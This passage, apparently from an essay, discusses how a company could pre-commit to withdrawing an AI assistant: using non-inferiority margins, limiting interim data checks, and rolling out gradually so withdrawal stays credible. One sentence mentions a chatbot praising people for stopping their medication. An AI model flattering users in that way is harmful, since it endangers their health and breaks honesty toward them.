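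The rule must also cover unclear results. Withdrawing the assistant only if a study finds a significant loss favours the product, because a small or badly run study will seldom find one. Letting the company continue only if the study rules out a loss of 0.03 standard deviations gives it a reason to run a good study. With 100,000 people in each group, the company could continue if the measured loss was below about 0.021 standard deviations.

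The company should also decide in advance how many times it will check the data. If it checks ten times during the year and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. Statistical methods can correct for this, but the company has to choose one beforehand. It also needs an exception for harms nobody predicted, since a rule about reasoning scores would not have prevented a chatbot from praising people for stopping their medication.

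A promise to withdraw a popular product is hard to keep, and Makena stayed on sale for years after its confirming trial failed. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator may lose the will to enforce a rule once a technology has spread. In their model, several policies can share the best worst-case result, but the gradually rising cap is the only one of them that the regulator would still want to follow at every later stage. The company could do the same by releasing the assistant to 100,000 people and writing down what results it needs before admitting a million. If the evidence is bad or late, it doesn't expand, and it has far fewer customers to disappoint if it withdraws the assistant.
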